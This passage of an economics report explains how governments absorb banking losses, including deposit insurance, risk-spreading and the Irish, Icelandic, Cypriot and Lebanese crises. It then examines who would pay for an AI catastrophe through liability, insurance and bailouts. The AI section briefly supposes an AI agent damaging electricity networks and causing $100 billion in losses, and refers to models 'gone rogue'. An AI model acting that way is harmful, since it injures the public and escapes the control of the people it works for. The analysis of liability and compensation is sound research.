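| 50 | 64 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 76.8 | 1.16 |
| 79 | all 100 | 0 |

Paying 79 people would take 101.12, more than the bank has. But joining a run becomes sensible well before that, once a depositor expects more than 56.25 percent of the others to withdraw, because waiting then pays less than the 1.28 available for withdrawing early. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes such a panic as in a certain sense irrational for the group but quite rational for each person in it. The depositors share 100 if everyone runs, compared with 168 if only the 25 withdraw early, so the run destroys 68 even though nothing was wrong with the asset.

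Almost any public event can set off a run. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Depositors who know the story is false may still run, because they expect others to believe it. To stop a run, the authorities have to convince depositors and let each of them know that the others have heard the same thing. Roosevelt's radio address in March 1933 was well suited to that, however much it contributed to ending the bank runs.

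Suppose the government guarantees the bank's promise of 1.28 early or 1.813 late, however many people withdraw. A depositor who can wait then gets more by waiting, whatever the others do. Only the 25 who cannot wait withdraw early, and the bank pays everyone from its own assets. The guarantee costs the government nothing and prevents a run that would have destroyed 68.

Deposit insurance works only if people think the government could pay. If all 100 depositors withdrew early, the bank would owe 128 and have 100. The government would have to cover the missing 28, and it could do so by taxing people, including those who had just withdrawn. A private insurer cannot tax, so it could fail in the run itself unless it held so much cash that the financial system could no longer put savings into long-term assets. Taxation, which Diamond describes as "the ability to take resources without prior contracts",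 lets a state make a large promise without setting money aside. He also notes that an insurance law binds the government in advance, whereas depositors can only hope for an emergency loan.

The bank could also stop the run on its own by paying the first 25 people and then closing until the asset matures. In the model, this works as well as insurance. Real banks do not know how many customers will need cash, so closing will shut out some people with urgent bills to pay, as the bank holiday of 1933 did nationwide.

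The result depends on the model's assumption that the asset is sound. Suppose each unit held until later will pay only 1.2 instead of 2. After the 25 have withdrawn, the remaining 68 units bring in 81.6, but the government has guaranteed the other 75 people 136. It has to pay the difference of 54.4, even though nobody panicked.

### Spreading a loss over taxpayers

Someone has to bear that 54.4, but a state can make it easier to bear by dividing it among many people. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* shows how much concentration matters with the example of a household that consumes 100 in a normal year but has a 20 percent chance of a flood that would cut this to 10. The average loss is 18, but a moderately cautious household would pay 42.5 to be rid of the risk. The extra 24.5 is the risk premium, the amount the household would pay just to avoid uncertainty.

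Suppose the household shares the flood damage with 99 others who live on higher ground. Each now stands to lose 0.9 instead of 90, which is hardly worth worrying about. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind turned this idea into a theorem about public investment in 1970. For a small risk, a person's risk premium is roughly ½ × A × variance, where A measures that person's aversion to risk and the variance measures how widely the outcomes are spread. Variance depends on the square of the amount at stake. If two people share a loss equally, the variance each faces falls to a quarter, and if n people share it, to 1/n². Adding up the premiums of all n people gives the total cost of bearing the risk of a loss L:

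n × ½ × A × Var(L)/n² = ½ × A × Var(L)/n

In the flood example, A is 0.012 and the variance is 1,296, so the total cost of the risk is about 0.78 if ten households share the damage and 0.08 if a hundred do. For a single household the formula gives 7.8, far below the true 24.5, because the approximation holds only for small losses. The cost of the risk approaches zero as more households share the damage, but the average total loss stays at 18.

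An insurer lowers its risk by combining many policies, most of which will not produce claims in the same year. Arrow and Lind, quoted in Gardner's *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (1979), point out that their result requires only that many people share the risk of one project, not that many projects be combined. On this account, a state could take on a single enormous risk that no insurer would accept.

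In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), Foldes and Rees set out and criticize the theorem's strict conditions. Each person's share has to shrink toward zero as the population grows. A bill split between taxpayers meets this condition, but a public good does not, because people do not divide it up and the total benefit rises with the number who enjoy it. Nor does a harm such as polluted air, since one person's breathing it does not leave less for the next. The government also has to compensate everyone who loses. Otherwise, part of the cost stays with a small group, and the theorem does not apply to their losses. Arrow and Lind admitted that full compensation was unrealistic.

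The loss also has to be independent of people's other income. If the flood strikes all hundred households at once, each loses 90 and sharing changes nothing. Foldes and Rees add that the tax system can link a loss to people's incomes even when the two were unconnected, because the loss changes taxes or public spending, which affect what people have left to live on. They conclude that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. Baumstark and Gollier (2014), in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, likewise limit the result to risks unconnected with those of the whole economy. According to the OECD, the British Treasury's guidance nonetheless ignores that connection, on the grounds that most projects are small relative to the economy, while many other countries take it into account.

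Arrow and Lind's theorem fits bank rescues poorly, because banks tend to fail when taxpayers are also losing jobs and income, as in 2008. It still supports the claim that a loss of a given size does less harm when a whole country shares it than when it ruins a few thousand depositors, but it cannot show that taxpayers bear bank losses at no real cost.

### Paying later

A government can ease the problem of bad timing by borrowing during the crisis and collecting the taxes in better years. Suppose it borrowed 6.7 percent of GDP, the median fiscal cost of a banking crisis in high-income countries, at 3 percent above inflation and repaid it in equal installments over thirty years. Each installment would be about 0.34 percent of crisis-year GDP. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year, the last installment would be less than 0.2 percent of GDP by then.

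A bank in trouble can offer lenders only the profits it will make if it survives. A government can offer them part of the future income of everyone it will tax, including people who are still at school. Most of these taxpayers had nothing to do with the failed bank. Lenders have to believe that they will exist and will pay. If lenders begin to doubt this, they charge the government higher interest or stop lending, which leaves it in much the same position as the bank.

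A government that borrows at home takes over spending power that savers would have used for something else. It adds to what the country can consume or build now only if it borrows abroad. This hardly matters for a bank rescue, because an insolvent bank lacks assets, not food or steel. If the government gives newly issued bonds worth 40 to the bank with assets of 60 and deposits of 92, the bank's assets rise to 100 and it again has capital of 8. No one has to produce anything, but taxpayers take on a debt that they will pay off over many years.

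### Creating money

Even the Bank of England could run out of cash. When the panic of 1866 began, it had £5.8 million in reserve. Bagehot reports that it lent £13 million of new money in the next few days, until the reserve was gone and the government had to help. An act of 1844 required the Bank to hold gold against every note it issued beyond the first £14 million. The government suspended the act in 1866, as it had in 1847 and 1857, so that the Bank could issue more notes.

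An ordinary bank that printed notes to lend during a panic would be adding debts without adding capital, and people would soon refuse its notes. Calomiris and colleagues explain that legal tender keeps its value even after the issuing bank's capital no longer supports it, because people can use it to pay their taxes and private debts. The power to create money thus rests partly on the power to tax. Central banks no longer have to hold gold against their notes. *The Politics of Last Resort Lending*, a political science paper, describes them as able, in principle, to lend unlimited domestic currency.

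The word "domestic" matters because a central bank can run short of anything it cannot create, such as another country's currency. In 1933 the Federal Reserve ran short of gold. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, follows Wigmore in describing that crisis as a run on the dollar. People expected Roosevelt to devalue the currency, so they withdrew money from banks they considered sound in order to exchange it for gold. The essay uses the episode to criticize the Diamond and Dybvig model, which it describes as closer to myth than to American banking history. If Wigmore is right, the criticism is fair for 1933, since a guarantee payable in dollars does little to reassure someone who distrusts the dollar. It applies less to runs such as those of March 2023, when depositors moved their dollars from one bank to another.

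New money can meet a demand for cash but not a shortage of goods. In a panic people want to hold more cash, and a central bank can provide it without much effect on prices because they are not trying to spend it. When the panic ends, borrowers repay the central bank and the extra money disappears. If a drought destroyed a fifth of the grain harvest, printed money would let some families outbid others for the remaining grain, but it would not produce any more. Prices would rise, and everyone who held money would lose part of its value, which economists call an inflation tax. Calomiris and colleagues describe this tax as a safety valve that governments gained when they stopped fixing their exchange rates, and suggest that it may have made them more willing to protect banks from failure.

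### The conditions for a working backstop

The five mechanisms work as well as they do because bank losses meet four conditions. Each condition comes with a question that also applies to losses outside finance.

1. The loss is a claim in money. A depositor who has lost $10,000 is whole again on receiving $10,000 from anyone, and taxpayers can divide that sum among themselves. Would payment put the victims back where they were? For a death, it would not.

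2. Much of the loss is a transfer or a fear. When house prices fall, sellers lose what buyers gain. When depositors run on a sound bank, the loss exists only because they expect it. How much would be left if everyone calmed down and the winners' gains were set against the losers' losses?

3. The productive economy still exists. Taxes, government bonds and money all draw their value from what people will go on producing. Will there be enough output after the event to pay for it?

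4. The rescuer stands outside the failure. The Bank of England in 1866 and the New York Reserve Bank in 1933 were both caught in the panics they were supposed to stop, and each needed help from a government that was not. Can the rescuer still act when the loss occurs, and do people expect it to?

The state can sometimes help even when a loss fails one of these conditions. If a flood destroys the houses in one valley, the second condition fails because no guarantee will bring them back. But the owners can rebuild with money, and the government and the rest of the country still function. The government can tax or borrow to spread the loss across many people, so that each bears only a small part.

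The third and fourth conditions are harder to do without. After a war that has destroyed most of a country's industry and brought down its government, people may still hold deposits, bonds and insurance policies payable in money. But the state that backed them has lost its tax base, and its currency may buy very little. Foreign governments may help if they stayed out of the war, since they would then be outside the failure.

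## Where have public rescues of banks failed or backfired?

A state can absorb bank losses only up to the amount it can tax, borrow or create. Ireland, Iceland, Cyprus and Lebanon reached that limit after 2008. Ireland took on its banks' losses and then needed a rescue itself. In the other three countries, depositors or foreign creditors lost money that the state could not replace.

### Ireland's guarantee

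Irish banks had borrowed heavily abroad to finance a property boom. By the end of the boom, the banks' assets were five times the country's annual output, according to a case study by the International Monetary Fund. In late September 2008, two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, Anglo Irish Bank was about to run out of cash. The government decided overnight to guarantee about €440 billion of debts at six banks. Its own net debt had been only €38 billion at the end of 2007.

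Honohan (2023) explains in *Distinctive Features of the Irish Banking Crisis* that the government acted on the Central Bank's advice that the banks had enough capital. If so, they were only short of cash, and a credible guarantee could solve the problem at no cost. Slattery recalls in *Banking crisis how the costs have evolved* that the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, called the guarantee "the cheapest bailout in the world so far". Money flowed back to the banks for the rest of the year.

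But the banks were insolvent. The Central Bank's most severe stress test, in 2006, had assumed that house prices would fall by 21 percent. In Dublin they fell by more than 61 percent after adjusting for inflation. A state agency paid €32 billion for property loans with a face value of €74 billion.

Rescuing Ireland's banks cost €64.1 billion, according to The Journal's *After four years and €64.1 billion, bank guarantee is finally scrapped*. Honohan puts the net cost at about €37 billion, or 27 percent of annual national income at the bottom of the slump. The state bore roughly a third of the banks' €108 billion in total losses, and shareholders and subordinated creditors bore most of the rest. The state's guarantee of the banks also delayed the closure of the worst ones. One witness told an inquiry by the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that there was no viable way to deal with Anglo Irish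 Bank until the guarantee ended in September 2010.

The Irish government's net debt rose tenfold to more than 100 percent of GDP by 2012, according to the campaign group Debt Justice. The banks account for only part of that increase. Tax revenue fell by 20 percent in two years as the building industry collapsed, and Honohan, who became governor of the Central Bank in 2009, argues that the budget would have been unsustainable even without the bank rescue. He also doubts that letting the banks default one after another would have gone better. Emergency central bank loans might have given the government time to design a narrower guarantee and to ask other European countries to share the losses.

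### How weak banks and a weak state pull each other down

A government that owes as much as the country produces in a year and pays 3 percent interest spends 3 percent of GDP on interest. If bank losses make lenders nervous and they ask for 8 percent, the bill climbs toward 8 percent of GDP as the government replaces old debt with new. The government then has to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow more, which gives lenders more reason to doubt that it can repay.

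A bank rescue that strains a government's finances can start what economists call a doom loop. The government's guarantee is now worth less, so depositors who relied on it withdraw their money. Banks that own government bonds lose capital as the bonds fall in price. They lend less, businesses close and tax revenue drops. The banks then need more capital from a government that has less money to give them.

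Ireland went through most of these steps in 2010. Investors demanded rising interest rates from the government, and in September it stopped borrowing from them. About €60 billion, more than a third of annual output, left the country in the last four months of the year. In November the government accepted loans of €67.5 billion from the IMF and the European Union. The following March, regulators announced how much more capital the banks needed, and rating agencies downgraded the government because it would have to supply most of the money.

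Honohan doubts that Ireland's banks were victims of a panic, since they had lost at least as much as their required capital. The government could pay its debts at lower interest rates, but at those of November 2010 it was heading for default or a much deeper recession. Because the IMF charged about 5.7 percent and the other first rescue loans were also expensive, doubts remained about whether it could pay. European lenders later cut their rates and gave Ireland longer to repay. These changes, along with repaying the IMF early and refinancing the debt from the failed banks, saved about 20 percent of a year's national income.

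### Iceland's foreign-currency debts

Iceland's three main banks grew from about the size of the country's GDP in 1998 to about nine times GDP in 2008. About 85 percent of their debts were in foreign currencies, but the central bank could create only Icelandic krónur.

Buiter and Sibert (2008), in *The Icelandic banking crisis and what to do about it*, estimated that Iceland's central bank might need $10 billion in foreign currency to survive a year-long run. It had $4.9 billion, including what it could get through swap lines with the central banks of Sweden, Norway and Denmark. In a swap line, two central banks exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange.

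Printing krónur to buy the rest would not have worked. Suppose all krónur together are worth $4 billion, and printing more does not change that total. If the central bank doubles the number of krónur, each loses half its value, and the new ones buy $2 billion. If it prints nine times the original number, the new krónur make up 90 percent of the total and buy $3.6 billion. No amount of printing could raise the full $4 billion. Buiter and Sibert derive a similar ceiling and consider it generous, because such a large sale of krónur would also frighten investors.

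All three Icelandic banks failed within a week in October 2008. Buiter and Sibert had stressed that a run could destroy even sound banks if nobody could lend them foreign currency. Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson (2017), in *The Rise, the Fall, and the Resurrection of Iceland*, found that the first write-downs came to €34.9 billion, about five times the banks' reported capital. Some of that loss came from selling assets in a crisis, but it was so large that the banks were probably insolvent before the run. In that case, more foreign currency would mainly have repaid the creditors who withdrew first.

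Iceland's parliament passed a law that put depositors ahead of bondholders. The authorities moved domestic deposits and most Icelandic loans into new banks, guaranteed those deposits in full, and left the other creditors with what remained of the old banks. The government refused to guarantee deposits in foreign branches, which started a long dispute with Britain and the Netherlands. Depositors in Iceland and abroad eventually got their money back because the law gave them priority. General creditors of the parent banks recovered only about 29 percent and lost €28.1 billion, roughly twice Iceland's GDP in 2007.

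Iceland's government put about 12 percent of GDP into the new banks, which contradicts the claim, sometimes made by admirers, that it simply let its banks fail. Benediktsdóttir and colleagues estimate the final net cost to the state at about 5 percent of GDP. Households' disposable income fell by about 20 percent. The króna also lost more than half its value against the euro in a year, which made households' foreign-currency loans harder to repay.

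### Cyprus and Lebanon

The trouble in Cyprus came partly from Greek government bonds, on which Cypriot banks lost more than €4 billion when Greece restructured its debt in 2012. By then investors had stopped lending to the Cypriot state, which needed about €17 billion, nearly a year's economic output, to rescue its banks and cover its own bills. The euro area and the IMF limited their loan to €10 billion because they doubted that Cyprus could repay more.

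In March 2013 the Cypriot government proposed a tax of 6.75 percent on deposits up to €100,000 and 9.9 percent on anything above that. Parliament rejected the plan, which would have taxed savers who believed that deposit insurance protected them. The final agreement spared deposits up to €100,000. At Laiki, the country's second-largest bank, larger depositors lost most of what they held above that limit. Bank of Cyprus converted 47.5 percent of uninsured deposits into its own shares, so a customer with €300,000 there had €95,000 turned into shares in a damaged bank. Laeven and Valencia record that banks closed for eight days and that limits on withdrawals lasted fourteen months.

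In Lebanon, the state, the central bank and the commercial banks had come to depend on one another. Banks paid high interest to attract dollar deposits, many of them from Lebanese people living abroad, and placed much of the money with the central bank. The central bank used dollars to hold the Lebanese pound at about 1,500 to the dollar, and it also lent to the government. Depositors saw dollars in their accounts, but much of the backing for those deposits was a claim on a central bank that had already spent the money.

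Fewer new dollars reached Lebanon in 2019, and in October its banks closed for two weeks. When they reopened, they rationed withdrawals, though no law set out who could withdraw how much. The government defaulted on its foreign bonds in March 2020. The central bank could still print pounds, but people with dollar deposits wanted dollars, and by 2023 the pound had lost more than 98 percent of its value. Laeven and Valencia cite an IMF estimate of about $70 billion in financial losses, more than 300 percent of GDP in 2022. IMF staff provisionally agreed in April 2022 to lend about $3 billion if Lebanon first carried out reforms, including a plan for its banks. Even the full loan would have covered only about 4 percent of the losses.

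Laeven and Valencia's estimates for the four crises show how little public spending on banks reveals about the wider damage.

| Country | Gross fiscal cost (% of GDP) | Output loss (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, from 2008 | 37.6 | 107.7 |
| Iceland, from 2008 | 37.6 | 34.5 |
| Cyprus, from 2011 | 18.0 | 59.3 |
| Lebanon, from 2019 | not available | 133.5 |

The gap between Ireland and Iceland partly reflects their currencies, not only Iceland's refusal to pay foreign creditors. Iceland's falling currency made its exports cheaper, while Ireland used the euro and could not devalue. Honohan notes that Irish wages stayed too high for a quick return to full employment.

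### Who rescued the rescuers

The IMF and European lenders mostly gave Ireland time to pay and took over little of the loss. The IMF earned about $1 billion in net income on its Irish loan. Honohan argues that European funds should have bought shares in the banks, which would have spread the risk beyond Irish taxpayers. The lenders also protected their own interests. Ireland considered making senior bondholders of two failed banks bear losses on about €5 billion of unguaranteed debt. The European Central Bank feared this would raise borrowing costs for banks elsewhere and effectively blocked the plan.

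Ireland benefited from a central bank that could create euros. That bank allowed large emergency loans to Irish banks when private lenders had fled, but Ireland could not decide how long the loans would last. Iceland had no such support. After its banks had failed, it received a $4.4 billion package from the IMF, the Nordic countries and Poland. The US Federal Reserve opened swap lines with 14 other central banks during the crisis, but not with Iceland's. At one point it was lending more than $500 billion through these lines.

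Each of these rescuers depends on someone else. The IMF gets its resources from member governments, and euro area states back their rescue funds with guarantees. Dollar swap lines work only if the United States is willing to create dollars for foreigners. The chain ends with a few governments and central banks whose currencies the rest of the world wants to hold, and they have no larger backer.

Cochrane and Seru (2024), in *Ending Bailouts, at Last*, argue that the United States has come close to its limit. They say that unexpected inflation after the $5 trillion of pandemic spending took about 15 percent of the value of government bonds, much as a partial default would have. Other economists put more of the blame for that inflation on energy prices and broken supply chains, so the episode does not show exactly where the limit is. Cochrane and Seru imagine a war over Taiwan in which the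 US government needs to borrow $10 trillion while also rescuing indebted companies. Investors might lend that much only at very high interest rates, or the attempt to borrow it might quickly cause inflation.

### The cost of a promise that nobody uses

Cochrane and Seru worry most about moral hazard, which they think builds up from one rescue to the next. Each crisis is larger than the last, and the government protects more people each time. Regulators add rules after each crisis, but banks find ways around them or supervisors miss an obvious risk. Supervisors had known of weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank for months and were still drafting an enforcement action when the bank collapsed. In its autumn 2022 stress test, the Federal Reserve examined the effects of falling interest rates, although it was raising rates at the time.

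Economists have tried to measure the subsidy that large banks get from lenders who consider them too big to fail. The IMF estimated in 2014 that it was worth between $15 billion and $70 billion a year in the United States, and up to $300 billion in the euro area. The ranges are wide because it is hard to separate expected rescue from other reasons why big banks borrow cheaply. The US Government Accountability Office ran 42 statistical models the same year. In all of them, larger banks paid less to borrow in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, they paid more from 2011 to 2013. This pattern fits the idea that lenders expect rescues, but the advantage appears mainly during a crisis, not constantly as critics often describe.

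Other evidence concerns deposit insurance more than size. Cochrane and Seru cite a study by Jiang and colleagues that found that lenders without insured deposits choose to hold more than twice as much capital as banks. The gap was widest for small and medium-sized banks, which few investors would call too big to fail. Optimism can also make borrowing cheap. In May 2007 investors in Anglo's subordinated debt accepted an interest rate only 0.25 percentage points above the rate banks charged one another. They may have expected a rescue, but Honohan describes a widespread belief that the Irish boom would last.

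### Can a government promise not to step in?

The main reply to Cochrane and Seru is that no government can credibly promise to stay out of a banking crisis. Benediktsdóttir and colleagues point out that once one has started, rescuing depositors looks cheaper than letting banks fail. Iceland rescued its domestic depositors even though it could not afford to rescue everyone. If they are right, a government should admit that it will intervene, charge banks for the protection and limit their risks in advance.

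Cochrane and Seru agree that the government has to protect creditors once a run is under way, and they do not blame officials for doing so. But they doubt that supervisors can keep the resulting risk small. Ireland's experience supports that doubt. The government planned to charge its banks €2 billion for a guarantee whose net cost was about €37 billion. A fee set in advance depends on an estimate of the risk, and supervisors had misjudged the banks' condition.

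Their alternative is to make runs almost impossible. Banks would finance risky loans with shares and long-term debt, whose owners cannot demand their money back whenever they want. Firms that took deposits would hold only central bank reserves or short-term government debt. Ordinary banks would have to raise their capital ratios by 20 or even 50 percentage points. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in 2023 that a much smaller increase would make credit more expensive and harder to get. Cochrane and Seru reply that extra capital takes a subsidy away from bank owners but costs society nothing. No large country has tried their system in full, so neither claim has been tested directly.

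### Making creditors pay

After 2008, governments tried a less drastic approach called a bail-in, in which the authorities cancel a failing bank's debts or convert them into shares. Irish subordinated bondholders took losses under such a law, and the European Union adopted broader rules in 2014. In June 2017 European authorities wiped out the shareholders and subordinated bondholders of Spain's Banco Popular and sold the bank to Santander for one euro, which cost depositors and the state nothing. But later that month Italy spent about €5 billion to wind up two regional banks while protecting their senior creditors. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in 2021 that such reforms had made large banks easier to close, though obstacles remained.

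In March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan ready for Credit Suisse that would have converted about 48 billion francs of the bank's bonds into shares. They also considered temporary public ownership, but arranged a sale to UBS instead because they thought it less risky. Cochrane and Seru conclude that governments will never use such plans for a giant bank. They argue that if the Swiss would not use theirs for a single troubled bank after years of preparation, they are unlikely to try it in a general panic. Cochrane and Seru also quote Lengwiler and Weder di Mauro, who argue that the plan could have worked and that choosing a sale does not prove otherwise.

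The Swiss decision shows that officials prefer a buyer when they can find one, but it doesn't show what they would do without one. UBS now has assets worth nearly twice Switzerland's annual output, and no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy it.

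## Who would pay for an AI disaster today?

The law specifies in advance who loses money first when a bank fails, but it sets no such order for a catastrophe caused by AI. As of December 2026, victims in the United States would have to sue the developer or the business using its system, and hope that the defendant's assets and insurance could cover the award. They would bear any remaining losses themselves unless the government chose to help.

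### Suing the developer

The Trump administration is counting on such lawsuits to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. President Trump has said the Justice Department should also step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, 2026, after the developer Anthropic disclosed a security breach, a new government task force told AI companies to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but did not specify the penalty for failing to do so.

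Under ordinary American law, a victim usually has to prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective, and that the carelessness or defect caused the harm. Courts have decided few cases on how careful an AI developer must be. A model's behavior also depends on both the company that trained it and the customer who gave it instructions, so each can blame the other. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share the responsibility. Congress has not passed a law answering either question.

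A claim is even harder to win when someone misuses the model. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen, the developer could argue that the terrorist's crime caused the deaths. American courts sometimes accept that argument, but they are less likely to if a careful company would have guarded against the crime. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that developers would probably escape liability for many harms that arise when AI systems from different companies interact, because nobody could trace the harm to one company.

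Even victims who win in court may not recover all their losses. Courts in many states refuse to award damages for lost income to people who suffered no injury or property damage. A bakery that closed for two weeks because a cyberattack had cut off its electricity might have no claim for its lost sales.

### What a developer could pay

Trout finds that the leading AI companies differ widely in their ability to pay $20 billion if a court holds them liable. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could almost certainly pay, although a parent company can sometimes shield its own assets if a separate subsidiary built the model. Startups have less that a court could seize, because much of their value lies in software and in the knowledge of their staff, many of whom work in California, where employees can leave for a competitor.

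Trout's company figures date from mid-2025, when a $20 billion bill could have bankrupted most AI startups. At least one, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since become much richer. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which is required before a company sells shares to the American public. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. At the midpoint, the sale would raise about $59 billion before fees.

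Anthropic has promised far more than that to its suppliers. By November its purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In the third quarter it had about $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million. The commitments run for up to two decades, so the company does not need the whole sum now. But paying $100 billion in damages would leave it with much less money for the computers it needs to stay in business.

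A disaster would also reduce the developer's income just as the claims arrived. Customers might leave, and the government might order the company to switch off the model. Trout notes that investors could put in more money or pull out, and a rush to sell assets could then force the company into bankruptcy. A high share price before the disaster would therefore be a poor guide to how much victims could collect after it.

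Trout does not think that limited assets are the main reason developers take too little care. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because both are racing for a market that they expect to be enormous. If that is right, the threat of a lawsuit will have a limited effect even on companies that could afford to lose one, since a founder who fears falling behind this year may give little thought to a rare accident.

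### What insurers would cover

Developers' existing insurance probably covers most everyday accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy that a customer relies on. Few policies mention AI, but courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favor. Insurers have started to limit this coverage. By late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

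Insurers offer much less protection against catastrophes. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for any single error. If the limit is $5 million per claim and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

Trout estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance. The largest individual policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are worth a few billion dollars, and some companies combine several. No AI developer is known to have bought anywhere near $20 billion of cover.

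American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital, so $20 billion is less than 2 percent of it. They cannot risk much more on one company because the same capital backs all their other policies. Trout roughly calculates that they have sold $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover in total, so they hold between 2.4 and 3.7 cents of capital for each dollar of cover. As with the deposit insurance fund, that is enough as long as most policyholders don't claim at once. But thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model, and a serious fault could hit all of them in the same week.

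Trout, who argues for making catastrophe cover compulsory, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI and so has an interest in finding that its customers need more of it. Anthropic has the opposite interest when it is trying to sell shares, yet its prospectus describes the same gap. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company's policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for such an incident, and that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to provide it. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that such losses could be beyond insurers' expertise.

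Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so the passage on insurance is not a forecast. But Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short in a much smaller case, when it did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company has also agreed to uncapped indemnities, which could leave it paying for other parties' losses as well as its own.

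### Who pays for a loss of $100 billion?

Imagine that an AI agent damages electricity networks in several states and causes losses of $100 billion. Injuries and damaged property make up $40 billion. The other $60 billion is income lost by businesses that suffered no physical damage. The table shows who would pay in six cases if the government did nothing.

| Case (amounts in $ billion) | Insurers | Developer | Victims |
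|---|---|---|---|
| Rich developer, liable for everything, with the most insurance available | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Rich developer, liable only for injuries and property, no insurance payout | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Developer with 131 in cash, liable for everything, goes bankrupt, no insurance payout | 0 | 44 | 56 |
| Small developer with assets of 5, liable for everything, with the most insurance available | 20 | 5 | 75 |
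| Same small developer, no insurance payout | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Any developer, not liable | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the bankrupt developer has $131 billion in cash, as much as Anthropic reported. Its suppliers can rent most of their computers to someone else but still claim $200 billion, an illustrative figure, for broken contracts. Victims and suppliers without collateral would normally share the cash in proportion to their claims. If those claims total $300 billion, they would receive about 44 cents on the dollar. An extra $59 billion from a share sale would raise that to about 63 cents. Any lenders with collateral would be paid from it first, leaving less for everyone else.

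The $20 billion from insurers is a high estimate for this example, since most policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure. But the table leaves out the victims' own life, health and property insurance. Those policies would shift part of the amount in the last column to other insurers, though their own exclusions and limits might apply.

### Help that nobody has promised

The government would respond through firefighters, hospitals and military engineers long before any court decided who was liable. Trout counts these emergency services, and relief for victims, as costs that the responsible company has passed on to the public. The company avoids these costs unless the government later recovers the money.

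Ordinary disaster relief would cover only a small part of a large loss. A household can get at most tens of thousands of dollars in federal grants, because the grants are meant to help people start again rather than replace everything they had. US law defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion, so a cyberattack that shut down computers without causing physical damage might not qualify. The president could still declare an emergency, which has a broader definition but normally releases less aid.

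Congress can do much more when it wants to, even for people and companies that had no prior right to help. Within two weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, it gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and offered them $10 billion in loan guarantees. The same law limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance cover and created a victims' fund, which paid about $7 billion to injured people and bereaved families. Those who accepted the money gave up their right to sue the airlines.

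If AI companies expect similar treatment, the result is charity hazard. According to Trout, this happens when the possible disasters are large enough to force the government to respond and the government considers the industry too important to lose. Trout considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out catastrophes such as AI agents bringing down infrastructure or criminals using AI to build biological weapons. The industry's importance is harder to judge, but administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as critical to national security and the economy.

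A disaster could also turn the public against AI companies. After the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the American and Japanese nuclear industries faced tighter regulation, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout reasons that a developer who expects such a backlash has less reason to count on a bailout. This is true of help for the company itself, but an angry public would probably still want the victims compensated. If the government paid them without recovering the cost from the company, the company would still benefit.

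BP paid most of the bill for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The Coast Guard directed the clean-up. Federal law capped BP's liability for most damages other than clean-up costs at $75 million, but within two months the company agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. The spill eventually cost BP about $65 billion. From a brief look at the case, Trout concludes that public charity was quite limited, although the companies responsible clearly relied on the government's emergency services and funds.

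BP paid more than three times as much as any insurance market might have covered. It could because it was one of the world's largest companies, with assets to sell and other oil fields still earning money. An AI developer that depended on a single family of models might have to withdraw them after a disaster and lose its main source of income. Investigators also knew whose well was leaking. After a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, they might never learn which AI model the attacker had used, or whether a model had made any difference.

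### Bailing out the company

Paying the victims of an AI disaster is different from rescuing the company that built the system, though people use "backstop" for both. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could help finance the company's chips and data centers. She soon retracted this, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that her use of the word had muddied her point.

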